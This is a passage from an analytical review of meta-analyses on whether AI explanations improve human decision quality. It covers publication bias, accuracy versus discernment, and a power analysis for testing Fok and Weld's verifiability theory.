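The meta-analyses include almost no probability forecasts. Both Haag and Schemmer et al. pooled only tasks with right and wrong answers. Some of these tasks resembled forecasts, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or a borrower would repay, but participants gave yes-or-no answers about past cases, not probabilities.

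The explanations studied also differ from the ones the analyst is likely to read. Haag's three types do not include written arguments, and Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, before most of the experiments with persuasive text from language models. The meta-analyses give no separate estimate for decisional guidance. Results on guidance would be hard to pool because, as Morana and colleagues found, researchers had no common way of describing it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) is about trust, not the quality of decisions.

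Neither Vaccaro and colleagues nor Haag found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results more readily. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that such a bias would favour studies in which people and AI did well together, so it is unlikely to explain their negative average. That argument does not apply to Haag's estimate of what explanations add, which is positive and so small that including a few unpublished failures could eliminate it. Haag's test detects small studies with unusually large effects, so it could miss a bias that affects large and small studies equally. Haag also had to exclude eight articles because their authors did not supply the necessary data.

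A more basic limitation is that the meta-analyses pool accuracy, which is a poor measure of discernment. In the example above, the AI was right 75% of the time and people who saw its explanations were right 72% of the time. On a task with two options, people could reach 72% whether they were good or bad at telling when the AI was wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy | Discernment |
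|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accepting | 88% | 76% | 0.66 + 0.06 = 72% | 0.12 |
| More selective | 76% | 40% | 0.57 + 0.15 = 72% | 0.36 |

A meta-analysis would treat these groups as identical, although the second is three times as discerning. An average effect near zero could therefore include both persuasive and informative explanations. Schemmer and colleagues read the articles individually and found several in which explanations made people accept more advice, but only one, the experiment on meals, in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

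### Whether verifiability explains the differences

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the advice. If so, most studies should show little benefit and a few should show a large one. The small average effect is consistent with this, but equally consistent with explanations never helping much, or with helpful and harmful ones cancelling out.

The spread between studies is more informative, and it fits the theory less well. When Haag removed five unusual results, *I*² fell from 50% to 15%, so those five produced most of the variation. The average rose slightly without them, from 0.09 to 0.10, so at least some of them were unusually bad results. It would have fallen if all five had been cases where checkable explanations greatly improved people's decisions. The theory predicts where explanations will help, but is less clear about why they would do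 serious harm.

Individual studies give the theory mixed support. The benefit in the experiment on meals fits it, because some explanations showed pictures of similar meals that people could compare with the one in front of them. The theory does not explain the results of two experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which people could not verify the answer. Both experiments explained the AI's predictions with simple rules describing when a prediction would stay the same, but the effect was −0.55 for forecasts of reoffending and 0.28 for estimates of income, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce.

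Tasks differ in so many ways that someone who already knows the results can usually find a reason why the successful explanations were easier to check. None of the meta-analyses recorded verifiability, so they can't show whether it would have predicted the results. Berger and colleagues' work on feedback comes closest, but users learn from feedback how often the AI has been right, not whether its current answer is right.

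Researchers could run a fairer test on the existing studies. Two people who had not seen the results would rate how easily a participant could use each explanation to confirm the answer, and the researchers would then compare the effects. Haag's comparison with predictions alone includes 68 results. If about one in six used a verifiable explanation, roughly the share that Fok and Weld found in their own set of tasks, there would be 12 verifiable cases and 56 others. Haag's published interval implies that single results vary with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of

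0.31 × √(1/12 + 1/56) ≈ 0.10

A difference would have to be about 0.28 standard deviations, or 2.8 times this standard error, for the studies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, that is between three and four points of accuracy. The existing studies could therefore detect a benefit as large as the theory's best examples suggest, but detecting a difference of one or two points would require new experiments that vary verifiability directly.
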